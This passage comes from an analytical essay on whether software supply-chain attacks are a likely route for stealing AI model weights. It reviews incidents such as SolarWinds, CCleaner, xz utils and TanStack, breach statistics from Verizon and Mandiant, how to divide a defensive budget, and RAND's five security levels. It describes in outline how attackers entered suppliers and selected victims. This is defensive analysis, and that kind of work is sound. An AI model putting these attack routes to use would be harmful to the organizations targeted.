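But a company with hundreds of suppliers is exposed through the weakest one whose code or logins reach something important, even if the average supplier is well defended. RAND gives older examples. Thieves entered the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A China-based group got into the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. In 2022 a gang reached up to 366 customers of Okta, which manages companies' logins, after breaking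 into one of Okta's vendors.

After breaking into a software supplier, an attacker also has to ship malicious code without anyone noticing. The SolarWinds attackers spent about 13 months inside the company and rehearsed before they started inserting their backdoor. A supplier with weak passwords but a closely monitored build system may be easy to break into and still hard to ship malicious code through.

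### Finding a supplier that serves the target

A determined state can work backwards from a target to its suppliers, though this can take a great deal of work. RAND cites press reports that the operators of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz. An AI developer's suppliers are easier to guess. Its public code lists many of its dependencies, its job adverts name its tools, and an attacker can safely assume that it uses Python packages.

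Most attackers in the known cases infected everyone who used a product and then looked for victims worth pursuing. An early example was CCleaner, a free program for tidying up Windows computers. In 2017 hackers hid a backdoor in a signed release, which stayed available for about four weeks. Their command server held a list of large technology and telecommunications companies and sent further malware only to computers on those companies' networks. Avast, which had just bought CCleaner's maker, estimated that 2.27 million people had used the corrupted version but found that only 40 computers had received the further malware.

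| Attack | Who received the corrupted software or command | Whom the attackers selected |
|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million users | 40 computers |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Up to 1,500 businesses | No selection. The ransomware ran wherever it could |
| 3CX, 2023 | Probably hundreds of thousands of customers | Fewer than ten machines that Kaspersky could see |
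| xz utils, 2024 | Users of test editions of Linux | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |
| TanStack, 2026 | An unknown number of machines | No selection. The worm stole credentials wherever it ran |

The rows count different things, so the ratios can't be compared closely. Early counts also tend to change. SecurityWeek's *CISA Says Many Victims of SolarWinds Hackers Had No Direct Link* reported that "a few hundred" organizations received a second stage from the SolarWinds attackers, while SolarWinds later estimated fewer than 100.

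The average chance of selection across all recipients can be very different from the chance for any one of them. If attackers selected 100 of Orion's 18,000 recipients, the average was about 0.6%. But if, for illustration, only 500 of the recipients were government agencies, security firms and large technology companies, and all 100 victims were among them, the chance would be 20% for each member of that group and zero for everyone else. A leading AI developer should assume it belongs to such a group. Thieves who don't select their targets, such as TeamPCP, are as likely to infect it as any other company that installs the compromised package, but its stolen credentials are worth more.

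### Whether the foothold reaches the guarded asset

How this route compares with others depends on which asset the organization is guarding. At GitHub, the attackers started from one employee's device and copied about 3,800 internal repositories, since a programmer's computer has to be able to read code. The SolarWinds attackers wanted information, much of which was in email. CISA found that they stole the certificate an organization uses to sign its login tokens, forged tokens that its other systems accepted, and targeted the mailboxes of important staff, including the people responding to the intrusion. They could get from a network-monitoring server to email because both trusted the same login system.

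Model weights are easier to keep off employees' laptops. OpenAI reported no evidence of lost intellectual property in either of its 2026 incidents, and neither Mistral nor its attackers have said that anyone took weights.

No public case shows anyone stealing a leading model's weights through poisoned software. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports on models from Meta and Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases, somebody passed on a copy that the developer had handed out. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a developer should consider who already has the weights before considering who might break in to get them.

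A developer can do most to undermine the argument at this step, by making the model weights unreachable from the office network. A poisoned training framework could still read them, but the 2026 attacks provide little evidence about that case, because most of them ran on laptops and build machines and stole credentials.

### What the route costs an attacker

The best-hidden attacks took years. The SolarWinds attackers spent nearly two years inside the company or its customers before FireEye found them, and Jia Tan worked on xz utils for almost 28 months before releasing the backdoor. If the xz attack took two people working full time at $150,000 a year each, it cost about $700,000. The real figure could be much lower, because small contributions such as spelling fixes don't require full-time work. Either sum is small for a government that stood to gain access to a large share of the world's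 Linux servers, but large for a criminal who wants to steal cloud keys.

In 2026, criminals found a way to do this with much less effort. In the TanStack attack, malicious packages appeared less than nine hours after the pull request, and the group behind it reached code at OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub. The Axios attackers needed about two weeks to deceive one maintainer. Researchers exposed both campaigns within hours, but the attackers still had time to steal credentials.

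The cost per victim is lower still, because one corrupted release reaches many organizations. RAND adds that the price of a single operation overstates what a state pays, since states build tools and infrastructure once and use them repeatedly. The SolarWinds attackers paid for the backdoor once, however many customers they used it on.

Other routes are often cheaper when the attacker has one target in mind. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer, although someone still has to get the target to plug it in. A phone call to a help desk costs less. A supply-chain attack makes most sense for attackers who want many victims, don't mind which ones they get, or have already failed to break in directly.

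#### The SolarWinds attackers used other ways in

In January 2021 Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Wall Street Journal that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) quotes him as saying that the campaign "should not be thought of as the SolarWinds campaign". CISA's investigations found that the attackers had sometimes got in by guessing passwords, trying common passwords on many accounts, or using poorly protected administrator logins that were accessible from the internet.

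The 30% is a rough figure. SecurityWeek points out that CISA did not clarify whether "no direct connection" included organizations that had received the corrupted update without using it. The other 70% can't be taken as the share that attackers entered through Orion, because CISA was investigating cases in which a victim had Orion but the attackers appeared not to have used it. Wales also said the attackers had compromised some victims before the corrupted updates went out. Volexity, a security firm, watched the same group break into one think tank several times, and only one of those intrusions came through SolarWinds.

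These attackers guessed passwords even though they had one of the most successful software backdoors ever found. A developer that spent its whole security budget on vetting vendors would still have been vulnerable to them. Wales also said that CISA knew of no other supply-chain compromise in the campaign, which suggests that even this group only occasionally found such attacks worth the effort.

### How often attackers come in this way

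Two large annual reports give very different figures for the role of third parties in breaches. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The 60% in that headline is the relative increase from 30% to 48%. The 2025 edition had already shown the share doubling from 15% to 30%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), third-party compromise accounts for 5% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify.

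The definitions explain much of the gap:

| Report | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 48% of breaches | Any involvement of a third party. Since 2024 this has included flaws in outside software the victim used, as well as data held by a supplier and stolen logins reused on a supplier's systems |
| Mandiant, third-party compromise | 5% of identified starting points | An attacker gets into one organization's accounts or infrastructure and uses them to reach others |
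| Mandiant, software supply-chain compromise | Part of a 13% "other" group | Listed separately, alongside brute force and several other techniques, with no figure of its own |

Verizon's figure therefore mostly measures something broader than poisoned updates. Verizon (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. Many of those flaws were in products the victim had bought. Mandiant also ranks exploits first, at 32%, and the three flaws it saw attackers use most were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, but it doesn't class these as third-party compromises. Mandiant would probably record the Kaseya attack as an exploit at the service provider and a third-party compromise at the provider's client.

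Verizon's example of a third-party breach, as reported by Expert Insights, is the 2025 attack on customers of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat tool. Thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other accounts, then used them to copy data. No malicious code ran on the customers' machines, so pinning versions and waiting a week before installing new releases would not have helped. The useful defence was to limit what each token could access.

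By Mandiant's figures, software supply-chain compromises like SolarWinds or TanStack have a share of at most 13%, and probably below 5%, since Mandiant listed third-party compromise separately at 5%. Some of these attacks may also be counted in other categories. If a poisoned package stole an engineer's password and the company lost data as a result weeks later, the breach could appear under stolen credentials (9%). If one gang sold the access to another, the breach could appear under prior compromise (10%).

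Both reports use data from 2025, so neither covers the attacks on Trivy, Axios, TanStack or Nx. The next editions will probably show a higher share.

*Breaking Trust* (2020), a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, collected 115 publicly reported software supply-chain attacks and serious vulnerabilities from the previous decade. It linked at least 27 of the attacks to states, including the CCleaner attack. This is good evidence that states had used the route for years before SolarWinds. It can't show how often they chose it over others, because nobody counted attacks by other routes in the same way.

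#### Why a hardened organization's share is higher

Average figures understate the importance of this route for well-defended companies. Suppose five of every 100 intrusions at ordinary companies come through suppliers. A hardened organization facing the same attacks might stop nine in ten of the other 95 by patching quickly and requiring security keys for login, which leaves 9.5. If those measures do nothing against poisoned software, all five supplier intrusions still succeed. They would then make up about a third of the total, 5 out of 14.5, although the organization is no more exposed to them than an ordinary company.

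The numbers are invented, and good internal security stops some supplier attacks. But the calculation shows why security teams at well-defended companies worry about suppliers more than the averages seem to justify. It also shows that a developer that still takes a month to patch its servers should fix that first, because it would gain far more from faster patching than from rebuilding its Python packages.

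#### Attacks that nobody found

Every figure so far comes from discovered attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on Mandiant's records, offers a partial check. It gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, but 122 days for espionage, and the median excludes intrusions that nobody ever notices.

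The public record of supply-chain attacks is probably less complete for quiet ones than for noisy ones. Scanners find most malicious npm packages within hours, so the record of those is probably close to complete. Someone caught the xz backdoor largely by luck, which is reason to suspect that other backdoors remain undetected, but no basis for estimating how many.

### Dividing the security budget

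A simple way to rank safeguards is by how many of the common routes each one helps against. Access tokens with narrow permissions, blocked outgoing connections and a separate login system for model weights limit the damage from a poisoned package, a stolen password, an exploited server or a dishonest employee. They deserve funding first because they help even if the developer has misjudged which route attackers will choose.

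Some supplier-specific safeguards need so little work that a developer should have them regardless of the base rates. A seven-day delay on new versions, a block on install scripts and an internal store of editor extensions take some weeks to set up and would have kept out most of the 2026 campaigns.

The expensive measures are those aimed at patient attackers: comparing independent builds, compiling frameworks from reviewed source, running trial installations for a month, and assigning engineers to open-source projects. They are worth their cost only for components with a path to the weights. A developer that expects interest from a foreign intelligence service should pay for them even though such attacks are rare, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the developer can't get the weights back.

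### RAND's five security levels

RAND offers a more systematic way to decide how much protection is enough. It defines five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the resources RAND assigns to each kind of attacker and apply the same levels to research know-how.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's resources for one operation | What RAND asks about suppliers |
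|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Check a program's reputation before adopting it |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The security team reviews every new vendor |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Track all installed software. Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must match the organization's own security |
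| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Allow only approved programs. All software, including dependencies, meets SLSA Level 3 |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Build software in-house or take it only from an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes everything below it. From level 3, the organization also needs independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail. RAND asks for two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet possible to reach.

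The supplier requirements become very demanding at level 3. Read strictly, that level rules out any volunteer project whose code can reach the weights, because one unpaid maintainer can't match an AI company's security. Level 4 requires build evidence that few public packages have, so a developer would have to rebuild hundreds of packages itself or stop using them. RAND admits that it would take a very significant effort to secure or replace the popular machine-learning platforms. It also calls SLSA's provenance requirements "far from a guarantee", even when they are met.

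#### Do the incidents fit the ladder?

Supply-chain compromises fit the scale of attacker levels only loosely. The SolarWinds operation looks like level 4 or 5 work because it had a patient team, good cover and many government victims. TeamPCP looks like level 3 at most, yet it copied thousands of internal repositories from GitHub, which has far better security than most companies. A state-backed North Korean group got into Axios with a fake meeting that any competent fraudster could have staged.

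The xz attack is the worst fit for RAND's levels, in which money, staff and time increase together. Jia Tan seems to have used little money and perhaps one or two people, but more than two years. The attack's cost puts it at level 3, while its duration puts it at level 5. Some attackers have patience without money or staff, and defences designed around attackers' budgets could fail to account for them.

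Expert opinion is similar. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply-chain compromise as feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. They thought hardware was much harder to tamper with, because that requires physical access or relationships with manufacturers. In RAND's scoring method, which the study adapted, the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the goal. The ratings therefore support the claim that almost anyone can get malicious code onto somebody's machine, but they don't show that an amateur could go on to steal a guarded model. The ladder describes that later theft much better than it describes the initial entry.

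#### The case for levels

RAND mainly argues that when flexible standards let each organization define its own needs, companies can end up with very different ideas of good security. This is tolerable when only the company suffers from its mistakes, but a stolen AI model could harm people outside the company, so governments and the public have an interest in a common scale. AI companies' own safety policies already tie protection to particular kinds of attackers, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it excluded state programs that specifically target it.

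Levels also help with planning. Isolated facilities and vetted hardware suppliers can take years to arrange, and a company that knows it will need level 4 for a future model can start early. The scale is also useful for assessing suppliers. A developer that says it can withstand a crime syndicate should be able to show that its vendors can too, or that their code can't reach anything valuable.

Experts agreed closely on what levels 1 and 2 should contain, so a developer that lacks those measures has no good excuse.

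#### The case against them

RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which ones mattered most. A company could therefore complete most of a level and still lack the measure that mattered. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another, so a single number for a company's security is misleading.

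A fixed list also becomes outdated. RAND's supplier measures, written before the worms of 2025 and 2026, don't include a release-age delay, which is probably the most effective low-effort defence against them. At level 3, RAND calls for critical security updates on employees' devices within two days, so a developer can add a seven-day delay only if it exempts verified security fixes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues brought the list closer to current attacks by adding pinned versions and separate environments for copying outside code at level 3, and reproducible builds for important software at level 4. The budgets assumed for attackers are probably outdated too, because an attacker with capable AI agents can do more with $10,000 than in 2024.

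Some requirements may be too strict for a company that has customers. At level 4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected installation in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, although it says the threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, an average of roughly 250 words of text a second. A busy AI service produces far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and some thought they would severely harm legitimate use.

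If nobody can meet a security level's requirements, a company might adopt the convenient half and still claim that level, and outsiders would struggle to tell. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, aims to make the top level more practical. It is written for AI data centres, takes researchers' productivity into account and can be updated. It is a first revision, and it concerns the rarest attackers.

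Someone assessing a developer can use the levels without relying on the number. They can ask which supplier measures for its claimed level the developer has skipped, which outside components those gaps affect, and whether any of those components can reach the weights.
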